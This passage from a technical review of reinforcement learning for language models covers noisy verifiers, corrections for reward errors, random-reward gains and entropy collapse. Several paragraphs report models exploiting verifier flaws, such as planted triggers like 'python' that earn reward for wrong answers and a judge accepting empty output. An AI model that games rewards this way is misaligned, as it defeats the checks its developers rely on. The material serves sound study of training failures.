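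The paper concludes that noise with a positive J affects the rate of learning but not its "fate", and estimates that a verifier with J = 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. That estimate is right when the model is right about half the time. If both error rates are 25%, the formula makes learning about nine times slower at 99% accuracy. With a clean verifier, the rewards hardly vary at that point, so dividing by σ enlarges the updates. A noisy verifier keeps the rewards varying, so the updates stay small. (The formula assumes large groups. With groups of eight, the slowdown at 99% is about 2.6 times.)

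To test the predictions, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems. They checked each program the model wrote with unit tests and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with eight programs per problem and no KL penalty, and they averaged five runs for each noise setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate test problems on the first attempt.

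| J | Wrong programs passed | Right programs failed | Test problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning switched where the theory predicted. The fall at J = −0.1 may be exaggerated, though, because the software gave no reward to programs that exceeded the length limit, which added false negatives. The claim about fate remains untested, since every noisy run was still below the clean one when training stopped.

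The two runs with J = 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine the speed of learning. Their difference is the opposite of what the late-stage rates in *Rate or Fate?* predict, though the paper cites it as support. Under those rates, the model's errors should eventually shrink faster when the verifier never fails a right answer, but the run with that verifier finished lower. The formula's early-stage predictions fit the results better. When a model is right only 13% of the time, σ is smaller if the verifier's errors are false negatives, so learning should be faster. The formula predicts that it will be about 2.3 times as fast with large groups and 1.25 times as fast with groups of eight.

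With a KL penalty, verifier noise changes the best policy. Under the Gibbs distribution, that policy's odds of a right answer are the reference model's odds times exp(J/β), so noise has the same effect as raising the penalty weight from β to β/J. If the reference model is right half the time and β = 0.1, the best policy is right 99.995% of the time with a clean verifier (J = 1) but only 88% of the time with J = 0.2. Longer training can't close that gap. At β = 0.001, the difference is far too small to notice.

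### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues tried to undo verifier noise. In their main experiments, the verifier passed 10% of wrong answers and failed 20% of right ones, so J was 0.7.

Their backward correction replaces each observed reward R with

(R − δFP) / J

which turns a reward of 1 into 1.286 and a reward of 0 into −0.143. A right answer now earns 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. These are the averages that a perfect verifier would give.

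The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, δFN, which is 0.2 here. It multiplies the update for a passed answer by δFN and the update for a failed answer by δFN − 1, or −0.8. For right answers, the weights average to zero. For wrong answers, they average −0.7, so training shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones.

Neither correction changes which answer training favours. Both amount to multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant. The constant has no effect on the average update, and the multiplier only changes the step size. In the original GRPO, the corrections have almost no effect, because subtracting the group's average removes the constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier. Cai and colleagues point this out, and therefore replace the division with a fixed scale.

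In their experiments, both corrections beat uncorrected training on six mathematics benchmarks and came close to training with clean rewards. The gap was also large on general tests that had nothing to do with the training problems. These are the scores, in percent, for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta:

| Training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 73.9 | 55.0 | 28.4 |
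| Clean rewards | 61.1 | 73.9 | 55.9 | 29.1 |
| Noisy rewards, uncorrected | 50.0 | 43.9 | 33.9 | 19.4 |
| Noisy rewards, backward correction | 60.8 | 73.8 | 55.6 | 28.8 |
| Noisy rewards, forward correction | 61.3 | 74.2 | 56.1 | 29.2 |

The J analysis doesn't explain why noise did so much damage here, since with J = 0.7 training should have been only somewhat slower, as it was in the programming experiment. The KL penalty can't account for the loss either, because its weight was only 0.001. The corrected runs also scaled updates differently from the uncorrected ones, so part of the benefit of correction may come from the scaling. Training on uncorrected rewards with the same fixed scale would separate the two effects.

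The gains were smaller with real verifiers. The researchers kept a rule-based checker as the main source of rewards and sent about 10% of its rejections to a small language model to keep a running estimate of the false negative rate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on the six benchmarks was 25.2% before training, 41.1% after training with the checker alone and 43.1% with the forward correction. Training on a language-model judge's verdicts raised it to only 29.6%.

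### Conflicting results on random errors

Researchers disagree about how much noise training can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and traced most of the disagreement to differences in the type of error and the training set-up.

In one of the most favourable results, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It reached 75.9% without noise. Flipping the rewards on half the questions stopped learning, as expected when J = 0. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards on only 30%, although J was still 0.4.

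The effect of reward errors also depends on whether they hit whole groups of answers or single answers. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best result within 2 points of clean training, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Ranking the two cases by J gives the wrong order, since J is 0.7 for the first and 0.8 for the second.

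Groups in which every answer is right are a likely explanation. Flipping every reward in such a group leaves the rewards equal, so GRPO still gets no gradient from it. If the verifier marks just one of eight right answers wrong, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, which pushes the model strongly away from a right answer. These pushes cancel on average but add a lot of variance, and a model that is already right most of the time produces many all-correct groups.

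El Mansouri and colleagues found that independent flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and without clipping the updates. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the set-up probably caused some of the loss. They also argue that these losses needn't contradict the bandit theory, which guarantees full recovery only without a KL penalty and with unlimited training.

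### Errors that favour particular wrong answers

Independent verifier errors lower the average reward of all right answers equally and raise that of all wrong answers equally. This narrows the gap between them, but a wrong answer earns more on average than a right one only if J is negative. If a verifier is especially likely to accept one particular wrong answer, that answer can earn the highest average reward even when J is high.

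Suppose a model is right half the time and otherwise gives one of 100 wrong answers, each equally often. The verifier always passes one particular wrong answer, fails the other 99, and fails 10% of right answers. Its false positive rate is 1%, so J starts at 0.89. But the wrong answer it passes earns a reward of 1, while a right answer earns 0.9 on average, so a policy that maximizes expected reward eventually gives only that wrong answer. The verifier hasn't changed, but its false positive rate is now 100% and J has fallen to −0.1.

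Egashira and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of failure in arithmetic tasks. When the verifier also passed wrong answers containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with clean training. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on how often the model used the trigger before training, multiplied by how much more reward than average the trigger earned.

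The starting frequency also introduces chance. Li, Wu and Liu trained a model on mathematics 10 times with a language-model judge that sometimes accepted empty answers, and 5 of the runs collapsed, mostly onto empty output. Every run used the same model and judge, so whether a run collapsed depended on what it happened to sample early on.

Wrong answer keys cause a different problem. Zhu and Kang replaced the reference answers for some questions with wrong answers that the model had given, so the verifier always failed the right answer and always passed one the model already tended to give. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The forward correction didn't help even when the researchers supplied the true error rates, because it assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. It also assumes that every right answer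 is equally likely to fail. Cai and colleagues tested a verifier that broke this second assumption, failing right answers 45% of the time in some formats, such as decimals, and only 5% of the time in others. J was at least 0.35 for every format, yet uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%. The forward correction did help in this test, raising the result to 31.9%.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies fixed reward errors by their effect on a policy gradient learner. Its theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a softmax policy whose logits are weighted sums of features.

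A reward error is obviously harmful when it gives a bad answer more reward than the best answer. A less obvious error gives a common bad answer a reward above the policy's current average but below the best answer's. The policy then moves to the bad answer first and can stay near it for a very long time, much like the model in the earlier example, which completed tasks honestly for a long time before it switched to a trick.

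Other errors do little harm. Overrating a bad answer usually doesn't matter if its reward stays below the policy's starting average, because training still makes it less common. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on very rare answers are also harmless, but only for a fixed length of training. With longer training, a rare answer with the highest reward can still come to dominate.

A reward error can help training if it underrates a mediocre answer. In one simulation, the best answer earned 1, a more common but mediocre answer earned 0.8, and all the others earned −1. With these true rewards, the policy first learned to give the mediocre answer and stalled there. When the researchers lowered the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the policy learned the best answer directly. They prove that the delay caused by stalling grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability shrinks.

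The same idea applies to partial credit. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. With partial credit, following each instruction earned 0.5; with all-or-nothing rewards, a response had to follow both to earn anything. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, whereas all-or-nothing rewards taught both. In some tests, however, the model learned both quickly with partial credit and failed without it.

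### Training on purely random rewards

If the reward is a coin flip, J is 0 and the reward carries no information about which answers are correct. Shao and colleagues nevertheless found that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that the gains largely disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

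Random drift alone doesn't explain such a gain, so something else must push the model towards right answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 80% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise, with a separate logit for each. Under coin-flip rewards, the gap between the logits doesn't grow or shrink on average. With small steps, the model would reach 99% right before 99% wrong in about 65% of runs, and 99% wrong first in the rest. Average accuracy across runs would therefore fall from 80% to about 65%.

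Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. If clipping stops training from raising a token's probability by more than 20% in one batch, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%. A token at 90% would have to reach 108% to hit the limit, so clipping never limits its rise. Random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems in the style of computer code, which may happen to help it on mathematics.

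A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. A third group of researchers calculated that the clipping effect is too small to matter. They also found gains with random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family, which they attribute to the strength of the model.

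Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The J = 0 run in the programming experiment adds some evidence, since it also clipped its updates and used a Qwen model, though a smaller and more general one. It gained only 0.6 points, so clipping doesn't always produce large gains from random rewards.

### The missing direct test

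A direct test would train a language model by reinforcement on options rewarded with fixed probabilities, then measure how often it chooses each one. A limited search of preprints found no such experiment. *TextBandit* (2025) uses suitable options, including a pair rewarded 65% and 30% of the time, but it prompts models without training them. In the closest training experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for answering either 1 or 2. Both answers always earned the same reward, so neither was the better choice.

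The noisy-verifier experiments give some indirect evidence against probability matching. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, so a right answer earned a reward on 60% of all questions and a wrong answer on 40%, as in the guessing task. The model scored 72% on MATH-500. If it had learned to give the answer it believed right only 60% of the time, it would have scored around 45%. This assumes the researchers sampled answers at an ordinary temperature, because temperature zero would hide a 60/40 split.

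The programming runs at J = 0 and J = −0.1 also fit maximizing better than matching. At J = 0, right and wrong programs earned rewards equally often, so matching between the two categories would have moved accuracy towards 50%. Accuracy instead stayed near its starting point of 12.8%. At J = −0.1, right programs earned rewards 50% of the time and wrong ones 60%, so matching would have meant about 45% accuracy, but accuracy fell almost to zero. The J = 0 result is weaker evidence because a small model may be unable to write correct programs for half the problems. The J = −0.1 result is harder to explain by limited ability, since the model could already solve some problems and almost stopped doing so when wrong programs earned rewards slightly more often.

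Test scores pool hundreds of different problems, so they give little information about the spread of a model's answers to any one problem. A direct experiment would be simpler. It would have the model answer with one of two words, reward the answer at random, and record each word's probability during training.

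## Why entropy falls when language models are trained on rewards

Few experiments have tracked how training divides a model's probability between two particular answers, but training software routinely reports a rougher measure of spread, the entropy of the next token averaged over everything the model writes. Some decline in entropy is expected as the model learns, because a policy can maximize expected reward without any spread. In many runs, however, entropy drops most of the way to zero within a few hundred steps. Researchers call this entropy collapse and worry that a collapsed model stops trying new solutions.

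### The early fall and the entropy–performance law

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and programming problems with verifiers, using GRPO and three related algorithms without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the total fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in test performance happened in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

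A simple curve fitted the relation between the two:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here R is the score on held-out problems, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. The highest score the formula allows is b − a, reached when entropy is zero. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, for example, the formula gives a score of 39% at an entropy of 0.25 and a maximum of 50%.

Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the next 200 steps, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Training with GRPO, RLOO or PRIME (which also scores intermediate steps) produced the same curve, so a and b seem to depend more on the model and training data than on the algorithm.

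The fitted curve is weaker evidence that models gain accuracy by losing entropy. Two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will usually fit a smooth curve, whatever the cause. The exponential form adds little evidence, because between entropies of 0 and 0.25, exp(H) differs from a straight line by at most about 3% of its total change.

Accuracy can also rise without a large fall in entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting value of about 0.37. Entropy ended at 0.31, compared with 0.018 under ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 20.4% to 45.4% with the bonus and to 45.0% without it. The ceiling therefore depends on the training method. Cui and colleagues also say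 that the law may not be universal, because other researchers saw different patterns with other models and with training data that the model hadn't generated.

### Entropy falls when likely tokens gain

A short calculation shows what makes entropy rise or fall. If training changes the logits by a small amount Δz, the probability of token v changes by about π(v) × [Δz(v) − the average Δz], where the average uses the policy's own probabilities. Putting this into the definition of entropy gives

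ΔH ≈ −Σ π(v) [Δz(v) − average Δz] ln π(v) = −Cov(ln π, Δz)

The covariance is positive when the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones. Entropy then falls.

Rewards enter through Δz. The ordinary policy gradient changes each logit, on average, by the step size η times the token's probability times its advantage A, so

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π, πA)

For the natural policy gradient, which changes each logit by η times the advantage alone, the formula becomes −η Cov(ln π, A).

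Suppose a model chooses its next token from X, Y and Z with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, so its entropy is 0.90. If X earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.6 and the advantages are +0.4, −0.6 and −0.6. With a learning rate of η, the logits change by 0.24η, −0.18η and −0.06η, and the covariance between these changes and the tokens' log-probabilities is 0.081η. If η is 0.1, entropy should fall by 0.0081. Recalculating entropy from the new probabilities gives a fall of 0.0082.

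| Right token | Its starting probability | Entropy change, ordinary gradient | Entropy change, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | −0.081η | −0.232η |
| Y | 30% | +0.057η | +0.092η |
| Z | 10% | +0.024η | +0.140η |

When Y or Z is the correct token, entropy rises at first because training moves probability away from the most likely token. Once the correct token becomes the most likely one, entropy falls towards zero.

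Most training starts in the situation of the first row, because a pretrained model tends to be right more often when it is confident. Suppose that X is right 60% of the time, Y 30% and Z 10%, so that the policy matches these probabilities exactly. The ordinary gradient then changes entropy by −0.029η on average, so a model that starts as a probability matcher begins to lose entropy immediately.

Noise in the verifier slows the fall in entropy but doesn't stop it. Errors that affect right and wrong answers independently multiply every average advantage by Youden's index J, so when J = 0.2, entropy falls on average a fifth as fast. The formula leaves out random drift, which tends to lower entropy even when every average advantage is zero.

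Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was large early in training, then shrank but stayed positive. It was larger on easy problems than on hard ones, where the model's confidence is a weaker guide to which answer is right. Most of it came from a tiny share of tokens. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the average covariance per token was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. The top 0.2% summed to about twice the net total, and tokens with negative covariance offset the excess.

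### Why two tests of the mechanism disagree

To check the theory, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, making one update per batch, and compared the covariance with the fall in entropy at each step. They treated each whole response as a single action. The two curves had similar shapes, starting high and then levelling off at a lower value.

Jin and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five training set-ups, but found generally weak rank correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy. This held for both versions of the covariance, which they calculated from the tokens' log-probabilities and advantages. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found a much closer match in 11 runs with Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved checkpoints, and the predicted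 and actual changes had a correlation of 0.97 and a slope of 0.99.

The two papers calculate the covariance from different quantities. Yu and colleagues appear to have used the measured change in every token's logit from one checkpoint to the next. The formula −Cov(ln π, Δz) follows from the definition of the softmax whatever caused the logits to change, so their result shows mainly that the approximation stays accurate over fairly long intervals. Jin and colleagues used advantages, so they also tested whether rewards change the logits as the theory assumes. Both results can be right if rewards don't change the logits that way.

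Jin and colleagues suspect that the optimizer causes the fall in entropy. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so small and large gradients produce steps of similar size. This can make entropy fall when plain gradient descent would raise it. For example, if X earns 0.26 on average, Y earns 0 and Z earns 1, plain gradient descent moves probability from Y to X and Z in roughly equal amounts, which raises entropy by 0.003η. On its first step, AdamW would raise the logits of X and Z by the same amount and lower Y's. Most of the probability that Y loses would then go to X, which would reduce entropy by 0.18η.

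The optimizer is only one hypothesis. Another is that the theory assumes every token has its own logit in every context, while the logits in a real model depend on shared weights. The choice of statistic may matter too. A rank correlation counts every step equally, and if entropy falls mostly in the first few dozen steps, the remaining steps are largely noise around a plateau. Yu and colleagues instead compared only four long intervals per run. Their count of correctly predicted directions is weak evidence by itself, because predicting a fall every time would score well if entropy fell in most intervals. The slope near 1 is better evidence. Training one model twice, once with plain gradient descent and once with AdamW, would test Jin and colleagues' explanation directly.

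### Low entropy doesn't always mean lost solutions

Entropy can fall because a model makes fewer mistakes, because it words its solutions more uniformly, or because it stops using some methods altogether. Only the last of these is mode collapse. Yu and colleagues separate them by splitting the entropy of whole responses:

H(response) = H(right or wrong) + P(right) × H(response | right) + P(wrong) × H(response | wrong)

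The entropy of the right responses splits again into the entropy of the solution method and the average entropy of the wording within each method.

Suppose a model is right half the time. Its right responses use two methods equally often, with four equally common wordings of each, and its wrong responses are spread evenly over 32 texts. The total entropy is 3.47. If training removes every error, entropy falls to 2.08, even though both methods and all their wordings remain. If training instead leaves one wording per method, entropy falls to 2.77. Removing one of the two methods is the most harmful of these changes, but it lowers entropy the least, to 3.12.

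Wrong responses also tend to have higher entropy per token than right ones. Yu and colleagues found this in all 12 of their trained models, and the difference was statistically clear in 10 of them when they compared right and wrong responses to the same questions. A model's average entropy will therefore fall if it becomes right more often, even if the average entropy of its right responses and that of its wrong responses stay the same.

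Responses can still vary a lot when the average entropy per token is close to zero, because the entropy of a whole text is the sum of the entropies of its tokens. Ordinary GRPO ended at 0.018 per token in Jin and colleagues' experiment. At that level, a response of 1,000 tokens has an entropy of about 18, equivalent to choosing evenly among some 60 million texts. Most of these may be trivial variations. Jin and colleagues found that entropy closely followed the variety of short word sequences in the responses, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but that variety is a measure of wording and doesn't distinguish between methods.

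Yu and colleagues sorted valid solutions by their core approach and checked the sorting against human judgments. They then calculated the effective number of methods, which is the exponential of the entropy over methods. One of their algorithms, a GRPO variant called GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero early in training. Its final models still had 84% of their original effective number of methods at 3 billion parameters and 86% at 7 billion, while the five other algorithms kept between 89% and nearly 100%. Entropy collapse can therefore leave most methods in place. However, GTPO lost the most methods at both sizes and also had the lowest pass@64. These figures come from one training run per setting and one model family.

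### Strategy collapse

A drop in accuracy late in training is a clearer sign of damage. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained Qwen and Phi models with five versions of reward training, two of which included a penalty for diverging from the original model. On the 2026 AIME problems, accuracy rose for a while in every version and then fell abruptly.

They attribute the fall in entropy to the loss of "strategies", which they define by how training updates interact. Two responses belong to the same strategy if making one more probable also makes the other more probable, and if updates to other responses affect both in similar ways. Strategies defined this way resemble methods in the everyday sense. When a language model sorted correct answers to MATH-500 problems by solution method, responses that used the same method were much more strongly linked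 than responses that used different ones.

Huang and colleagues explain the drop with two theorems. The first says that GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, will very probably concentrate almost all the probability for a question on one strategy if training continues while accuracy stays above zero. The second says that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies across the whole test set, and that this number grows at least in proportion to

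m × N^(P − γ)

where N is the number of questions, P is the accuracy, m is the smallest number of strategies the original model had for any question, and γ measures how often a response to one question gives the answer to another. Training reduces the number of strategies until it is too small for the current accuracy, and accuracy then has to fall.

The first theorem agrees with the rich-get-richer dynamics, in which the most common of several equally good answers becomes more common still. The second is less convincing as a general explanation, because a model with one reliable method for each question could still answer all of them correctly. Cui and colleagues' models levelled off as their entropy approached zero, and the GTPO models solved 61% and 71% of MATH-500 problems at the end of training. Huang and colleagues also report that on GPQA, a science test, strategies could concentrate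 without a collapse in accuracy. They attribute this exception to the test's multiple-choice format. With only four possible answers, responses to different questions often coincide, so γ is close to 1 and the theorem requires very few strategies.

Accuracy can also crash simply because responses get too long. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, the share of MATH-500 problems solved fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%.

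Huang and colleagues' best evidence for their account is an experiment in which they tried to preserve strategies. They gave the model hints towards four methods for each problem and added a term to the objective that kept any one method from growing faster than the rest. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2026 AIME problems reached 56.7%, compared with 43.3% under GRPO, and didn't collapse. The hints alone brought no improvement, so the added term seems to have mattered. But it might have helped in ways other than preserving strategies, because it also makes correct responses that use neglected methods more probable.

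They propose a warning signal that is cheap to calculate during training:

MEI = ‖Σ vᵢ‖² / Σ ‖vᵢ‖²

Here vᵢ is the gradient of response i's log-probability with respect to the logits. The index is 1 when the gradients for a question's responses point in unrelated directions, and it equals the number of responses when they all point in the same direction. In their GRPO runs, the index passed a threshold of 1.013 early in training, well before accuracy fell.

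### Clipping and covariance remedies

Cui and colleagues had little success with the two obvious remedies, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.001 barely changed entropy, and one of 0.01 made it explode. A weight of 0.005 kept it steady but did no better than other methods. The KL penalty also kept entropy steady but lowered accuracy. Several newer methods leave the reward unchanged and adjust how much each token's update counts.

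One of these is DAPO's asymmetric clipping, also called Clip-Higher. GRPO normally clips changes to a token's probability at about 20% in either direction. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower limit unchanged. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that tokens clipped at the upper limit would mostly have raised entropy, while those clipped at the lower limit would mostly have reduced it. Relaxing only the upper limit therefore lets through more of the updates that increase entropy.

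Clipping isn't the main cause of collapse, however. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight updates per batch and with one. With only one update, clipping has no effect because the policy is still the one that generated the answers. Entropy still fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero in both cases, mostly in the first 50 steps. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, final entropy was 0.018 with ordinary clipping, 0.067 with no clipping and 0.54 with Clip-Higher. Clip-Higher can overshoot, since it left entropy higher than before training.

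Cui and colleagues designed two methods to limit the effect of the few tokens with very high covariance. Clip-Cov randomly picks 0.02% of the batch's tokens from those with high covariance and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov penalizes the model for moving the probabilities of the highest-covariance tokens far from the previous policy. It applies this penalty to 0.2% of the batch for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for a 32-billion one. When entropy under ordinary GRPO reached its plateau, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high.

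Three groups have compared these methods on mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The benchmarks and sampling settings differ between groups, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Method | Cui and colleagues, 7B | Cui and colleagues, 32B | Jin and colleagues, 7B | Yu and colleagues, 3B | Yu and colleagues, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 45.0 | 24.4 | 31.7 |
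| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 44.0 | – | – |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 45.0 | 27.8 | 28.6 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 43.5 | 23.4 | 35.7 |

The covariance methods helped most in their inventors' own experiments, especially with the larger model. Results elsewhere are mixed. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, Clip-Cov was the best of the methods in the table at 3 billion parameters and the worst at 7 billion. The 7-billion run, the one with the overlong responses, crashed, so its score comes from a checkpoint saved before the crash. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once, and a single AIME problem changes their average by 0.7 points, so small differences mean little.

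Jin and colleagues also tested whether selecting tokens by covariance matters. They left out the same number of tokens as Clip-Cov but chose them at random from those with positive advantages. Random selection gave almost the same accuracy, 44.9%, but entropy ended at 0.06 instead of 0.21, so selecting by covariance helped preserve entropy without making the model much more accurate.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book of training runs on one or a few graphics processors, describes a series of attempts to stabilize a model that answers questions by searching. The model's entropy collapsed at first, then exploded in the second and third versions. In the fourth, Clip-Higher alone wasn't enough to stabilize it. In the fifth, with Clip-Cov, entropy rose and fell by less each time.

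Another approach reweights tokens by their advantages. Jin and colleagues argue that positive advantages cause most of the collapse. The model samples likely tokens most often, so rewarding sampled tokens usually strengthens those that were already likely, while penalizing them moves probability to the alternatives. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with positive advantages, and at 0.88 with only negative advantages. Their method adjusts the weight on positive advantages during training to hold entropy near 0.2. It scored 45.7% on the mathematics tests, compared with 45.0% for GRPO.

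On programming problems, which the training didn't include, the same model scored 6.9%, compared with 12.4% for GRPO. Some of this gap may come from how Jin and colleagues ran the test. They sampled every answer at temperature 1, where a flatter distribution produces more mistakes, and a single wrong token can break a program.

Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, reweights tokens by their estimated effect on entropy. It multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, with

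λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

where D is the total estimated decrease in the batch and U is the total estimated increase. If D is 3 and U is 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5, so they cancel. Xu and colleagues report that OPEFO had the steadiest entropy and the best overall results of the methods they compared, using two Qwen models and six mathematics benchmarks. But OPEFO estimates each token's effect from its advantage, and estimates of this kind tracked entropy poorly in Jin and colleagues' tests. There is also a built-in cost, since a policy whose entropy never falls can't put all its probability on the best answers.

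Developers can also sample at a higher temperature during training. In the simple bandit model, this only delays the fall in entropy. If the update uses the same temperature T as the sampling, each logit moves 1/T times as far, and each movement has 1/T times the effect on the probabilities. The policy then follows the same path T² times more slowly. In the 60/40 guessing task, with a step size of 0.05 and an even start, the averaged update takes about 5,400 steps to give answer A 99% of the time at temperature 1, and about 12,200 at temperature 1.5. The logits of the model trained at 1.5 are further apart by then, so sampling it at temperature 1 gives answer A 99.9% of the time.

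## Training methods that aim for a spread of answers

Clipping and higher temperatures slow the loss of entropy, but they don't change which policy earns the most reward. Other methods change the training target, so that training should converge to a policy that spreads probability over several answers. Only some of these targets amount to probability matching.

### Four targets for the guessing task

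In the 60/40 task, A earns an average reward of 0.6 and B earns 0.4. The table shows the probability of saying A under each kind of target, assuming the reference model says A and B equally often.

| Target | Probability of saying A |
|---|---|
| In proportion to average reward | 60% |
| In proportion to exp(average reward/β), with β = 1 | 55.0% |
| The same, with β = 0.1 | 88.1% |
| Even over good answers, if both A and B count as good | 50% |
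| Even over good answers, if only A counts as good | 100% |
| Highest likelihood of the observed right answers | 60% |

The likelihood target matches the chance that each answer is right, regardless of the size of the rewards. The reward-proportional target does so here only because each answer's average reward equals that chance. If a right B earned 2 points instead of 1, the average rewards would be 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, and a reward-proportional policy would answer A 43% of the time, although A would still be right in 60% of rounds. Adding one point to every reward in the original setup would change the reward-proportional target for A to 53% but would not change the exponential targets.

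### Comparing an answer with its own past rewards

Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn made an early proposal in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (2023). Their action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE) compares a reward with what the same answer usually earns, rather than with what the policy earns on average.

In a simple version, the learner keeps an estimate q of each answer's average reward, starting at zero. After sampling an answer and receiving a reward R, it adds η(R − q) to both that answer's logit and q. When the estimates reach about 0.6 and 0.4, the logits therefore differ by about 0.2. The policy is then a softmax over the average rewards, and it samples A 55.0% of the time.

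With the usual advantage, A keeps gaining probability because it does better than the mix of A and B. With this method, a typical run of wins for A no longer counts as an improvement once the learner predicts it.

Where the policy settles depends on details unrelated to the odds. If the logits moved ten times as fast as the estimates, the final gap between the logits would be 2 and the policy would produce A 88% of the time. Any initial preference would also remain. With the ordinary softmax update, which scales each change by one minus the answer's probability, the final split also depends on the path of training.

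### Inverse probability scaling

Common answers appear more often in the samples, so they receive more updates. Sinha and colleagues propose cancelling this advantage by dividing each reward by the answer's probability. Their algorithm, IPS-GRPO, has four steps:

1. Sample a group of answers to the same prompt.
2. Calculate each distinct answer's share of the group.
3. Divide each reward by that share, or by a minimum value ε if the share is smaller.
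4. Run the usual GRPO update on the scaled rewards.

Suppose a group of eight answers contains six As and two Bs. If A wins 60% of the time and B 40%, the As earn 3.6 in total and the Bs 0.8. Dividing each total by that answer's share of the group, 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, gives 4.8 and 3.2, a 60/40 ratio that doesn't depend on how often the model sampled each answer.

Sinha and colleagues show that the averaged update then changes the logit gap at a rate of

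(0.6 − 0.4) − [p − (1 − p)] = 1.2 − 2p

where p is the probability of A. The gap grows when p is below 60% and shrinks when it is above, so the policy settles at exact probability matching. The general resting point gives each answer a probability proportional to its average reward, provided no reward is negative.

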